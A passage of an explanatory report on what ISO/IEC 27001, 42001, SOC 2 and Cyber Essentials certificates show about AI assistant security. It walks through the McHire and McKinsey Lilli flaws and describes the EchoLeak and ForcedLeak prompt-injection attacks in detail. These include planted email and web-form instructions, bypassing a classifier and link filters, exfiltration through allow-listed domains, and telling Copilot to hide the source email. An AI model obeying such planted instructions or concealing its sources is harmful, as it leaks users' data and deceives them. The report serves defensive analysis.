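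ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI policy approved by senior management and an *AI system impact assessment*, which examines how the system could affect individuals, groups and society. In an ordinary security assessment, the vendor may consider mainly the damage to itself and its clients. The impact assessment must also cover harm to other people, such as someone who once complained about a late parcel and whose address the assistant could send to a stranger. It must address foreseeable misuse, such as hostile emails, as well as intended use.

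Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls. Some cover the system's life cycle, from requirements and design to testing, deployment, monitoring and event logs. Others cover the quality, preparation and origin of data. The vendor also has to give users the information they need, which for the assistant could include a warning never to let it send replies without approval.

None of these requirements sets a level of resistance to attack. The vendor has to define how it will verify the AI system and which criteria it will use. One vendor might require that none of 500 hostile emails makes the assistant disclose a record, and another that 95% of the assistant's replies are polite and accurate. An auditor could question the second vendor about security, especially if its own risk assessment mentions prompt injection, but could not cite a figure in the standard that the assistant had failed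 to meet. The guidance attached to the controls does mention threats specific to AI, giving the examples of data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns), stealing a model and reconstructing its training data.

#### The rules for certifiers

The first edition of ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, appeared in July 2025. ISO (2025) describes it as adding requirements for certifiers' competence and rigour to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition's catalogue entry, links the need for specific competence criteria to how new the market is. Companies could seek certification for about a year and a half before these rules were final, so a buyer who receives a certificate from 2024 could ask what the auditors knew about AI. Auditors who meet the new rules should ask better questions about the helpdesk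 vendor's risk assessment.

#### Guidance on attacks

ISO/IEC 27090 deals more directly with attacks on AI systems. Serbia's standards institute lists its publication date as 14 October 2026 (ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026). The standard is meant to help organisations understand the consequences of AI-specific threats, and to describe how to detect and mitigate them. Work on it began in 2022, according to ISO27001security, an independent commentary on this family of standards.

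The document is guidance, so a vendor cannot be certified against it and can keep its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate without following it. It could still change audits, because a vendor that leaves attacks on its AI assistant out of its risk assessment will find that harder to defend once an ISO document describes such attacks. ISO27001security observes that the document concentrates on detecting threats. An attack as inconspicuous as the one on the helpdesk platform would be difficult to detect.

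### Whether certified organisations suffer fewer incidents

A management system could make customers' data safer even if no auditor looks at the vendor's AI assistant, because a vendor that patches its servers and closes old accounts gives attackers fewer ways in. Whether certification has this effect is hard to measure because companies choose to seek certification rather than being assigned it at random. Careful firms are more likely to seek certificates, and they might have had fewer incidents anyway. Other firms improve their security because they have just had an incident, which makes security measures look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison.

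The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same medium and large businesses and larger charities more than once, shows the second problem. Among organisations that had suffered a harmful incident before the first interview, the rate of gaining a full set of five basic technical controls by the second was 2.5 times the rate of losing it. Among those with no incident, the ratio was 1.1. Size also complicates the comparison, because large businesses were more likely than medium-sized ones to say they adhered to ISO/IEC 27001 (24% against 16%) and also reported more of several kinds of attack.

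Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to correct for timing. They used a compulsory Israeli government survey from 2020–21 and analysed 993 firms that knew of an official security directive issued in 2017. The firms reported which of 20 precautions they had and whether they had dealt with an attack, successful or not, in the previous 12 months. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. The researchers then used an *instrumental variable*, a factor that should affect incidents only through its influence on the number of precautions. They chose whether the firm had fully implemented the directive, which it would probably have done before the incidents.

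With this correction the relationship reversed. For the riskiest firms, which were large, sold online and used cloud services, the estimated chance of an incident fell from 80% to 42% if they adopted six basic precautions, including two-factor login, prompt updates and malware detection. The size of the effect depends heavily on the instrument. Firms that had fully implemented the directive averaged 15.8 precautions, and 42% of them had handled an incident, compared with 14.7 precautions and 49% for the rest. The result therefore depends mostly on a difference of about one precaution. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign of vigilance, and vigilant firms may protect themselves in ways the survey didn't count. The study is still good evidence that a raw comparison can point in the wrong direction, although it examined precautions rather than certificates.

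Research on ISO/IEC 27001 itself is less conclusive. Øyvind Toftegaard studied certification and technical security at Norwegian electricity grid operators in 2023. According to his NTNU staff page, he found a significant positive effect for small operators, an inconclusive one for medium-sized operators and a negative one for large operators. Mirtsch (2021) surveyed 125 certified German companies about their motives for certification and the effects they had experienced, but had no uncertified group for comparison. A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major data breaches, but a sample of breaches can't show how often certified organisations avoid them.

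Other researchers have looked at share prices, with conflicting results. Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security*, found that ISO/IEC 27001 certification was followed by unusually low returns. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, based on 111 announcements, found a positive reaction. Both studies measure how investors reacted to the certificate, which is a poor guide to whether attackers got into the company's systems.

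#### Cyber Essentials and the insurance figures

The UK government has made the strongest claims for a different certificate, Cyber Essentials, which it launched in 2014. It requires five kinds of technical control: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. At the basic level, an assessor reviews the organisation's self-assessment. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent technical tests. Both certificates last a year.

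Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the government, compared survey answers from 606 current or former certificate holders with answers from 516 organisations that had never been certified. It didn't try to measure the scheme's effect on successful attacks, because these may be rare and organisations may not report them. Of the current and former holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. Their confidence is weak evidence, since organisations that had never been certified rated their own understanding of security about as highly.

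The samples also differ in how they were recruited. Certifiers and the scheme's operator sent the survey to certificate holders, and nobody knows how many received it. The researchers recruited most of the comparison group by telephone, and 6% of the organisations they contacted that way took part. Pye Tait Consulting acknowledge that the results may be biased and say that fully proving causation is extremely difficult.

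The evaluation also cites the NCSC's annual review for 2023, which reported that organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer insurance claims in 2022 than organisations with the same policy but no certificate. A later NCSC figure, from the provider of the free insurance included with certification, is 92%. In a UK government speech for the scheme's tenth anniversary, the speaker presented the 92% as proof that the scheme improves security. The government repeated the figure in a 2026 press release with the words "proving it works".

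Claims are real events, and comparing organisations with the same policy removes one difference between the groups. But certification was not assigned at random. An organisation that obtains the certificate may also train its staff and keep better backups, which would lower its claims even if the certificate had no effect of its own. Claims can also miss incidents, for instance when a small firm forgets that its certificate came with free cover. A gap as large as 92% makes it plausible that the controls account for some of the difference, but it doesn't show how much.

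The anniversary speech also included the claim that organisations that require their suppliers to be certified have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation the government published the same day, 8% of certificate holders said they had noticed such a reduction, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

For the evaluation, Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 53 organisations that were certified to ISO/IEC 27001 but not to Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The answers are self-reported, and with so few organisations, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Still, one would expect this result from a standard that lets each company decide which controls it needs.

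None of these studies examined AI features. The incidents in the Israeli survey happened in 2019 and 2020, before the term "prompt injection" existed. The five Cyber Essentials controls would not stop the helpdesk attack, because it needs no malware or stolen password.

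## McHire and Lilli: conventional flaws in AI platforms

Attackers may be able to reach the data behind an AI assistant through conventional flaws, without deceiving the model. In 2025 two researchers reached the records behind McDonald's hiring chatbot by guessing a password. In 2026 a security start-up reported that it had broken into an internal assistant at McKinsey, the consulting firm, through a flaw in how the software built its database commands. Auditors and penetration testers have looked for both kinds of weakness for decades, but these two flaws apparently remained in place for years.

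### A forgotten account at McHire

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website run by Paradox.ai where applicants chat with the company's bot, Olivia. Olivia collects contact details and preferred shifts, and applicants also take a personality test. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh by the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, describes what they found on the platform in a few hours.

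The researchers first applied for a job and tried prompt injection on Olivia, the AI chatbot. This failed, apparently because the bot could only choose from prepared responses. They then tried the login page for restaurant owners. It directed McDonald's users to *single sign-on*, a central login that many systems share, but it also had a small link for Paradox.ai's staff. There they entered 123456 as both the username and the password, which logged them in as administrators of a test restaurant.

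The account alone exposed little, since the restaurant's listed employees all worked for Paradox.ai. Carroll and Curry then applied for one of the restaurant's jobs and examined the request the site used to fetch their application. It contained an applicant number, about 64,185,742. When they tried a lower number, they received a real applicant's name, email address, phone number and other details, along with a token for logging in as that person. The server returned this data without checking whether the test restaurant's account had permission to see it. Security specialists call this flaw an *insecure direct object reference*, or IDOR.

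In the helpdesk attack, every permission check returns the correct result, whereas McHire lacked a check that a programmer could add. The researchers reported the problem late in the afternoon of 30 June 2025. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox.ai confirmed the next evening that it had resolved the issues.

The number of people affected is uncertain. Carroll and Curry put it at more than 64 million, which matches the applicant number rather than a count of records. Paradox.ai wrote in *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the records contained no candidate's personal information. If each number stands for one record, the total would be below about 32 million, but the company gave no figure. It also wrote that the researchers downloaded only seven records, five of them with personal information, and that no other outsider had used the account.

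### Paradox.ai's audits and penetration tests

Paradox.ai announced in February 2019 that it had completed audits for ISO 27001 and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Its press release, *Paradox Receives ISO 27001 And SOC 2 Type II Security Certifications* (2019), lists all five SOC 2 categories, four of which are optional. The company told customers that the report showed it "continually adheres" to the criteria, although a Type 2 report covers a past period. It also promised them "enterprise-grade security" on its platform.

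An ISO 27001 certificate doesn't support a promise about a platform. Some certifiers print this limit on the certificate. Marcum RAS's *Certificate of Registration* for another company, Stairwell, carries a notice that the certificate relates to the management system and not to products or services, and that Stairwell may not show the certifier's mark on its products.

Paradox.ai says that nobody had logged into the test account since 2019, but it does not say when the account was created. The account may have existed during the 2019 audits, or an employee may have set it up months later, so the auditors may have had nothing to find. The company's own later reviews are harder to excuse, because the account had been idle for at least five and a half years when the researchers tried it. Quarterly reviews would have given the company more than twenty opportunities to close it.

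Paradox.ai had also since raised its password standards, but without changing this account's password. An auditor who read the current standards would have found nothing wrong with them. To discover the problem, the auditor would have had to ask whether the company had applied them to existing accounts.

When the journalist Brian Krebs asked the company how it had passed its audits with such practices in place, it said that it did not hold contractors to its internal security standards at the time of the 2019 audit, and that this had since changed (Krebs on Security, 2025). The reply doesn't establish that a contractor created the test account, or show whether the auditors left contractors out or knew that they were held to different standards.

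An exception for contractors can undermine an otherwise accurate audit. Suppose a helpdesk vendor requires its employees to use two-factor login, while outside contractors set up accounts for new customers with only a password. An auditor who checks 25 employees will find that they all follow the rule, but an attacker can still use a contractor's password to reach the same customer records.

Krebs also found evidence that the problem went beyond one old account. In June 2025, malware on the personal device of a longtime Paradox.ai developer in Vietnam stole hundreds of passwords, most of them weak or reused. The developer had used the same seven-digit password for the Paradox.ai accounts of several large clients, including Lockheed Martin and Pepsi. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords still worked and that it had required single sign-on with a second login factor since 2020.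 But the thief also obtained the developer's single sign-on password and a login cookie valid until December 2025. Depending on the system's settings, such a cookie can let a thief skip the second factor. The stolen credentials are evidence of poor security practice, but Krebs does not report that anyone used them to take applicants' data.

Paradox.ai says that none of its penetration tests, which Krebs describes as annual, found the issue. The company has not explained why, but several reasons are plausible. The testers may have attacked the applicants' pages and the McDonald's login without trying the link for Paradox.ai's staff. They may have worked on a separate copy of the platform that didn't include the old account. To find the missing access check, they would also have needed an account that could view applicants. With one, they could have requested another restaurant's applicant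 by number, a routine step in testing a website.

The security specialist Ermis Catevatis, cited in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, says that SOC 2, ISO 27001 and two other established frameworks already describe the processes that Paradox.ai neglected. McDonald's called the lapse "unacceptable" and blamed Paradox.ai, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald's Job Applications at Risk*.

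### CodeWall's account of Lilli

McKinsey's consultants use Lilli to search the firm's research and to work on documents and client projects. According to McKinsey's *Building Lilli at the speed of change*, a team developed the first version in about five weeks in 2023, tested it with 200 users for nearly a month, and opened it to all employees by October. The security company CodeWall attacked Lilli on 28 February 2026 with an automated agent that had no login, and published *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* nine days later.

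The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's *endpoints*, the addresses at which software accepts requests from other programs. Twenty-two did not require a login, and one of those 22 saved users' searches to a database. Each search arrived as pairs of names and values, such as the name "search_text" with the value "retail banking" (an invented example).

Lilli's developers had protected the values with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, but the software inserted the names directly into its database commands. As D'Angelo explains in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, parameterised queries do not protect such names, so developers need another safeguard, such as a fixed list of permitted names. CodeWall's agent put fragments of SQL in place of the names and used the database's error messages to improve each attempt.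 After fifteen rounds, it began to receive live data.

CodeWall claims that within two hours the agent could read and change the entire production database. It says the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 57,000 user accounts and 728,000 files. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack cost $20 in AI model fees.

CodeWall sells automated attack testing and ends its post with an invitation to prospective customers, so it has a commercial reason to make the attack sound serious and easy. Price is the company's only employee, according to the Financial Times article *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. D'Angelo, who accepts the general outline of the attack but not every figure, is also a co-founder of the AI security vendor Promptfoo.

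### McKinsey's reply and the unverified claims

McKinsey (2026) confirmed that Lilli had a vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm "identified no evidence" that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. McKinsey did not say how many records were accessible, whether an attacker could have changed Lilli's instructions, or why earlier tests had missed the flaw.

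CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts conflict less than they seem to. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), an independent commentary, distinguishes between data an attacker could have reached, data the attacker opened and data the attacker took. CodeWall's large numbers are mainly for data an attacker could have reached, while McKinsey's denial concerns access to client data. CodeWall reports that its agent retrieved an employee's identifier, which would not count as client data.

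No one has independently confirmed CodeWall's numbers. CodeWall published neither the text of its attacks nor screenshots, and the commentary suggests that some figures could be row counts rather than records the agent retrieved. It is also unclear what CodeWall means by files. It says the agent obtained filenames, each with a direct download address, but a person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the firm stored the files separately and that they were "never at risk".

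Price says that McKinsey's team read and amended the post before he published it. If so, he is less likely to have invented the attack, although McKinsey has not endorsed his figures. He also regards McKinsey's public policy on reporting vulnerabilities as permission to test. But according to the commentary, nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli's live system, and such a policy doesn't automatically permit an outsider to explore a production database.

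### How a database flaw can change the assistant

According to CodeWall, the same database held Lilli's system prompts, the model's standing instructions on how to answer, how to cite sources and what to refuse. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them with a single database command, though it doesn't claim to have done so.

A change like this would affect every user because the standing instructions are part of the context in every conversation. If the application reads them from a database, an attacker who edits them there can change every user's next conversation without retraining the model or releasing new software. As D'Angelo points out, the attacker doesn't need to fool the model either, because the application itself supplies the altered instructions.

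Suppose an attacker gained this kind of access to the helpdesk platform and added a sentence telling the assistant to copy every reply to an outside address. That sentence would affect every conversation, whereas a hostile email affects only those in which the assistant reads it. The added sentence would not pass through the vendor's email filter. Training the model to favour the developer's instructions over text in emails would make it more likely to follow the attacker's sentence, which would be among the developer's instructions. If the vendor reinstalled an earlier version of its software, the sentence would still be in the database.

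CodeWall gives other examples for Lilli, such as subtly wrong financial advice that consultants would trust because it came from their own tool. It adds that an altered prompt "leaves no log trail". *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* calls this too absolute, since a company may log changes to its database or keep earlier versions of its prompts. Outsiders don't know whether McKinsey did either.

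They also can't confirm that the attack would have worked. The vulnerable endpoint saved searches, so it must have had permission to write to the database. Whether it could also change the instructions depended on how McKinsey had configured the database, and only CodeWall has publicly described that configuration. A cautious developer would let the search feature write only to the table of searches and would set up an alert for any change to the instructions.

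The SOC 2 criteria on access and change management are broad enough to cover this risk, although Rajat Rai, a security director at the Indian sports platform Dream11 quoted in The Stack, thinks traditional security frameworks have no category for it. The helpdesk vendor could require a second person to approve every edit to the instructions and could record each approval, as it does for code. The auditor could then sample the edits. A vendor that treats the instructions as content, like the text of a help page, might never record its edits.

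### Finding such flaws before an attacker does

Neither CodeWall's post nor McKinsey's statement mentions an audit or certificate covering Lilli, so that case is evidence only about testing. McHire is relevant to all three documents that vendors show buyers.

A buyer reading a SOC 2 report should check whether its system description covers contractors and test systems that connect to real data. The administrator of McHire's test restaurant could access real applicants' data, although the restaurant looked harmless because it had no real staff. A helpdesk vendor might leave a demonstration account out of scope without noticing that the account can also search paying customers' records.

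ISO/IEC 27001 has controls on keeping an inventory of assets and reviewing access rights, but both depend on the vendor's lists being complete. A manager can review every name on the list of accounts and still miss one that nobody entered. To catch it, the vendor has to export the accounts that exist in each system, compare them with the list, and close any that have no owner or recent use. Auditors and buyers can ask to see this comparison.

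The buyer needs to know which login pages and endpoints the penetration testers attacked, and which kinds of account the vendor gave them. Testers who saw only the screens available to a logged-in Lilli user might never have found the 22 endpoints that required no login. Even a wide scope doesn't guarantee that testers will find a flaw. Price says that McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration testers missed this one for more than two years, though McKinsey has not confirmed this. Price also says that OWASP ZAP, a widely used scanner, missed it. Most testing tools try hostile values and pay little attention to field names, according to *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*.

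An AI feature can't be safe without conventional security, so a vendor is partly right to present its certificates as relevant to one. Olivia withstood the researchers' brief attempt at prompt injection, but a guessable password still left applicants' records exposed. Vendors can remove much of the danger to their customers by closing old accounts, requiring logins and checking access to each record.

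Defences against prompt injection also depend on finding and fixing conventional flaws. The helpdesk vendor might limit its assistant to the records that an email's sender may see. But if its record search had McHire's flaw, the assistant could still retrieve any customer's record by changing an ID number.

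## EchoLeak and ForcedLeak: prompt injection in the products of certified vendors

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office work, send out a company's internal data. They reported the flaw privately, Microsoft fixed it in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. Aim Labs, then the research department of the start-up Aim Security, called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Between the report and the fix, one certifier audited Copilot under ISO/IEC 27001 and found no faults, and another issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for it.

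In September 2025 another security company, Noma Security, disclosed a similar weakness in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, and named it ForcedLeak. Researchers demonstrated both weaknesses, but there is no public evidence that an attacker used either against a real customer.

### How one email got past four safeguards

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the employee's mailbox, files and chats for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's context, a technique called *retrieval-augmented generation*. An outsider with no access to the company's Copilot can still add text to the employee's mailbox by sending an email, and Copilot may retrieve that email even if the employee never opens it.

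*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) is Aim Labs' own account of the attack. To make Copilot more likely to retrieve their email, the researchers wrote a long one with sections on common office topics, such as leave of absence, and repeated their instructions in each section. A question about any of these topics could then bring the email into Copilot's context. Security specialists call such an attack *zero-click* because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything, although somebody still has to ask Copilot a question.

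The instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information in its context and add it to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. A browser requesting that address would send the information to the attacker. Microsoft had four safeguards that might have prevented or exposed this.

The first was a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions and keep them from reaching the model. The researchers got past it by wording their email as if it were meant for the employee, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Ordinary office emails often ask people to collect information, so an email like this gives a classifier little to detect. Ravia adds that developers lack good collections of real attacks to train such classifiers on.

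The second safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses, but missed a variant that puts the address separately from the link's text. If this had been the only gap, the attacker would still have needed the employee to click the link.

The researchers removed the need for a click by having Copilot include an image, because browsers load images automatically. The third safeguard was a *content security policy*, which lists the domains from which the browser may load a page's images. The list excluded the attacker's server but included Microsoft's own domains, and a Microsoft Teams service on one of them would fetch any outside address it received. The browser contacted Microsoft, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's service passed the request to the attacker's server with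 the data in it. The researchers had first found a similar route through SharePoint, but it required the employee to accept an invitation from the attacker.

The fourth safeguard was that Copilot normally shows which documents it used for an answer, so the employee might have noticed a strange email among them. But the attacker had written in the email that, for compliance reasons, the reader should not refer to it, and Copilot left it out. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the victim would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

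Microsoft could repair the link filter and the Teams service as it would any other software. Reddy and Gujral classify the Teams weakness as *server-side request forgery*, in which an attacker gets a trusted server to make a request for them. Security testers were looking for this kind of flaw long before language models existed. The classifier is harder to repair, because more training would not guarantee that it catches the next hostile email.

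Ravia sees the central problem as a "scope violation", in which an email from outside the company made the model use data from inside it. David C's rule is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule would have prevented the violation, but it would also have stopped Copilot from combining a client's email with the company's own files.

The invented helpdesk assistant would be easier to attack than Copilot. Copilot couldn't send emails on its own, according to Reddy and Gujral, so the researchers had to find another way to get the data out. The helpdesk assistant can put the data in its reply.

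### Severity and affected customers

Security teams rate flaws from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3, or critical, and the same score appears in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, or high, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft and the US database both rated the attack as requiring neither an account nor any action by the victim.

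Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Ravia reports that Microsoft went slightly further and confirmed that no customers were affected. Customers would have had trouble checking either statement, because the leaked data would have left through a Microsoft address that any company using Teams contacts all day, and Copilot's answer would not have mentioned the email. Microsoft ran both Copilot and the Teams service, so it was in a much better position to look for signs of an attack, but outsiders have to rely on its word.

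*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar difficulty with ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on the research agent in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The researchers hid instructions in an email to a user who had connected the agent to Gmail. The agent then sent inbox data from OpenAI's servers to an outside address, so the request might never have appeared in the records of the user's browser or employer. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is no public evidence of victims in this case either.

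Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection extracted data from an AI product in commercial use. They worked from Aim Labs' publication, so their paper does not independently confirm the attack. Their claim that it was the first also needs qualifying, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack on the same product. In that demonstration, a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, using invisible characters. The user had to click the link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024, about six months before Aim Labs reported EchoLeak.

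### Which documents covered Copilot

The table compares the dates of the flaws with those of Microsoft's audits and certificates.

| Date | Flaws in Copilot | Audits and certificates |
|---|---|---|
| February–July 2024 | A researcher's email attack that needs a click; Microsoft fixes it | |
| January 2025 | Aim Labs reports EchoLeak to Microsoft | |
| 24–28 February 2025 | | BSI audits Microsoft 365, including Copilot, under ISO/IEC 27001 and finds no faults |
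| March 2025 | | Mastermind issues the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Microsoft announces on 25 March |
| April–May 2025 | Microsoft makes initial repairs, then completes the fix | |
| 11 June 2025 | Microsoft and Aim Labs publish EchoLeak | |
| 26 August 2025 | | Microsoft reports that its SOC 2 Type 1 audits include Copilot |
| March 2026 | | Copilot passes a second ISO/IEC 42001 audit with no faults |
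| 4 June 2026 | Microsoft publishes another flaw that could disclose information | |

#### ISO/IEC 27001

BSI's audit in February 2025 was a yearly surveillance visit covering ISO/IEC 27001 and four related standards on privacy, cloud services and business continuity. In the resulting *Assessment Report*, Katherine Read notes that Microsoft had added Copilot to the scope since the previous audit. By the February audit, Microsoft had known about EchoLeak for more than three weeks and had not fixed it.

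Read's page on Copilot explains how a request travels between five components: the chat connection, the connection to programs such as Word, the software that coordinates requests, the storage and language-understanding layer, and the interface to the language model. The auditors tested these "system flows" and concluded that they followed the same requirements as other Microsoft 365 services. The page does not record a test with hostile content.

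The ISO/IEC 27001 part of the visit took two and a half days, and the report lists 26 people within the certificate's scope. In that time, the auditors also had to consider email, file storage, Teams and several other services used by companies around the world. The length of an audit depends mainly on the number of people in scope, so a product with a very large number of users can receive a short visit.

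#### ISO/IEC 42001

The second certificate was specifically for AI. According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025), it covered Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. Its issuer, Mastermind, was accredited by the International Accreditation Service, so a recognised certifier had certified the right product. ISO/IEC 42006, the dedicated rules for certifiers of AI management systems, came out four months later.

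#### SOC 2

Microsoft's SOC 2 coverage was more limited. The company's *SOC 2 Type 2 overview* names Exchange, SharePoint and Teams among the services in scope, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot. It does name Copilot Studio, a separate product that a hurried buyer might mistake for Microsoft 365 Copilot. The overview describes an annual Type 2 examination of Office 365 that runs from October to September, and a mid-year Type 1 examination for new services.

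georgerozo's *Staying Ahead of Compliance* (2025), an August post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, said that Copilot was included in Type 1 audits and that Type 2 coverage was planned for 2026. It did not date the Type 1 report, so an auditor may have given an opinion on the design of Copilot's controls before Microsoft fixed EchoLeak. However, a customer in the first half of 2025 could not have had a Type 2 opinion on how those controls operated. A customer might have missed this because Microsoft had long had a Type 2 report for the email service that would have received the hostile email.

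### Whether EchoLeak contradicted the certificates

Microsoft's ISO/IEC 27001 audit concerned its management of security, so EchoLeak did not contradict the result. An appendix to BSI's report explains that an organisation's certification does not imply that its product meets any standard. Ignoring Aim Labs' report, or having nobody responsible for dealing with it, would have counted against the certificate, but Microsoft dealt with the report.

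BSI's report records deadlines of 30 days for fixing high-severity vulnerabilities and 90 days for moderate ones. Microsoft counts these days from the release of a patch, which suits known flaws in the software on its servers. It scans that software daily across more than two million machines and other assets. EchoLeak took about four months to fix, but this does not conflict with the deadlines, because they had not started until Microsoft wrote and released a patch.

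The report also notes that Microsoft's risk register contained no "severe" risks in February 2025. Microsoft scores each risk from 1 to 5 on three scales and multiplies the scores. A severe risk needs at least 100 out of a possible 125, which requires at least two fives and a four. Such a register also covers broad risks rather than individual flaws, which engineers track elsewhere. A customer therefore could not tell from the absence of severe risks whether a stranger's email could extract data through Copilot.

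The earlier attack gives more reason to question the audit, because under ISO/IEC 27001 an organisation should look for the causes of its problems. By February 2025 Microsoft knew that an email could make Copilot collect private data and put it in a link. A demanding auditor could have asked how Microsoft had since tested for similar emails and other ways for the data to get out. Microsoft may have had a good answer, since it had several safeguards by the time Aim Labs attacked. EchoLeak shows that these safeguards were insufficient, but it doesn't show that Microsoft failed to look for further weaknesses.

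The ISO/IEC 42001 announcement is harder to reconcile with the incident. Bell told customers that an independent party had validated Microsoft's capabilities "to effectively manage risks and opportunities" in developing and running Copilot. A customer could easily take this to mean that Copilot resisted known attacks. Microsoft already knew of an unrepaired flaw when it published this statement, and later rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

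The certificate supports the narrower claim that Microsoft had a process for managing this risk. It plainly did, because it had identified prompt injection and built a classifier against it. Microsoft could decide for itself how well the classifier had to work. In its advice to buyers, it describes tests before release that include adversarial prompts and "risk acceptance thresholds". A buyer would have needed those thresholds and the test results to know how Copilot would handle a hostile email.

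Copilot had no SOC 2 Type 2 opinion that EchoLeak could have contradicted, and a Type 1 report would have covered only the design of Copilot's controls.

### What Microsoft's processes delivered

Aim Labs reported the flaw to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles such reports. SiliconANGLE (2025) also dates the report to January and notes that Aim kept the details private until Microsoft had addressed the flaw. If either company had published them earlier, attackers could have copied the method while it still worked.

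Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. To the best of Ravia's knowledge, no setting or change in behaviour could have protected them before the fix. Between January and May, their safety therefore depended on nobody else finding the flaw and on Microsoft having people who would work on it. An ISO/IEC 27001 audit can give customers in this position useful evidence about how a vendor handles reports. BSI's auditors examined Microsoft's incident procedures and response team during the same visit.

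Microsoft also published an advisory with a number and a severity rating, although it had already fixed the flaw and customers did not need to do anything. It said the purpose was "further transparency". Without the advisory, the public would have had only the account of a company that sells protection against such attacks. Certification may not have caused any of this, since a company of Microsoft's size needs a response team regardless.

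EchoLeak took much longer to fix than the conventional flaws at McHire and McKinsey, which the vendors closed within about a day. It depended on several weaknesses, and Aim Labs had reported more than one way of combining them. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now removes unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content. They also mention reports that customers can restrict Copilot's use of outside messages in some situations. The first change makes it harder to get data out and the second reduces the hostile text that reaches the model, but neither improves the model's ability to distinguish instructions from data.

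### ForcedLeak: the web form and the lapsed domain

In the ForcedLeak attack, Noma Security's researchers wrote instructions in the kind of web form companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. Salesforce stored the instructions as part of an ordinary enquiry. When an employee later asked the AI agent about that enquiry, the agent followed the instructions and collected other customer data, which it added to a web address outside the company.

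As with EchoLeak, the attacker's address had to be on an allow-list. The registration of one domain on Salesforce's list had expired, so an outsider could register it and receive whatever the agent sent there. The software would still treat the domain as trusted.

A conventional audit could have found the lapsed domain. Salesforce, like Microsoft, offers its customers SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates, and both kinds of audit can include the upkeep of lists of trusted domains. An auditor could pick ten domains from the list and ask who owns each one, when its registration expires and who last confirmed that the software still needs it. But the auditor would have to know that the list existed, and a random sample that small could easily miss the one lapsed domain in a long list.

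The same auditor would probably have found nothing wrong with the web form. A conventional tester checks whether a form accepts program code or SQL and whether it limits the length of an entry. ForcedLeak's instructions were written in ordinary language, which the form had to accept because potential customers use it to describe what they want. The agent also had permission to read the records, as the helpdesk assistant does. To find this weakness, a tester would have had to submit a hostile enquiry, ask the agent about it as an employee would, and watch what the agent did.

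Renewing the domain would have stopped the attack that Noma demonstrated. But the agent could still have followed a stranger's instructions, and an attacker could have tried to get data out another way, such as through an email that the agent was allowed to send.

Checking registrations would not have prevented EchoLeak, because Microsoft still owned the domain that carried the data. A reviewer would have had to check what each service on the permitted domains did with a URL it received. This is still conventional security work, but it requires an experienced tester rather than an auditor checking renewal dates.

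### Copilot's 2026 audit and later advisories

Copilot passed its second ISO/IEC 42001 audit in March 2026 with no faults and no suggested improvements. Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* calls this a recertification, while Collab365's *Microsoft 365 Copilot passes another AI governance audit* describes a surveillance audit, which fits a certificate issued a year earlier. Since the first audit, Microsoft had made GPT-5 the default model, offered Anthropic's Claude models as an option and brought Copilot Studio under the same management system. The same certificate would still cover a customer who switched from one company's model to another's, although the two models might respond differently to the same hostile email.

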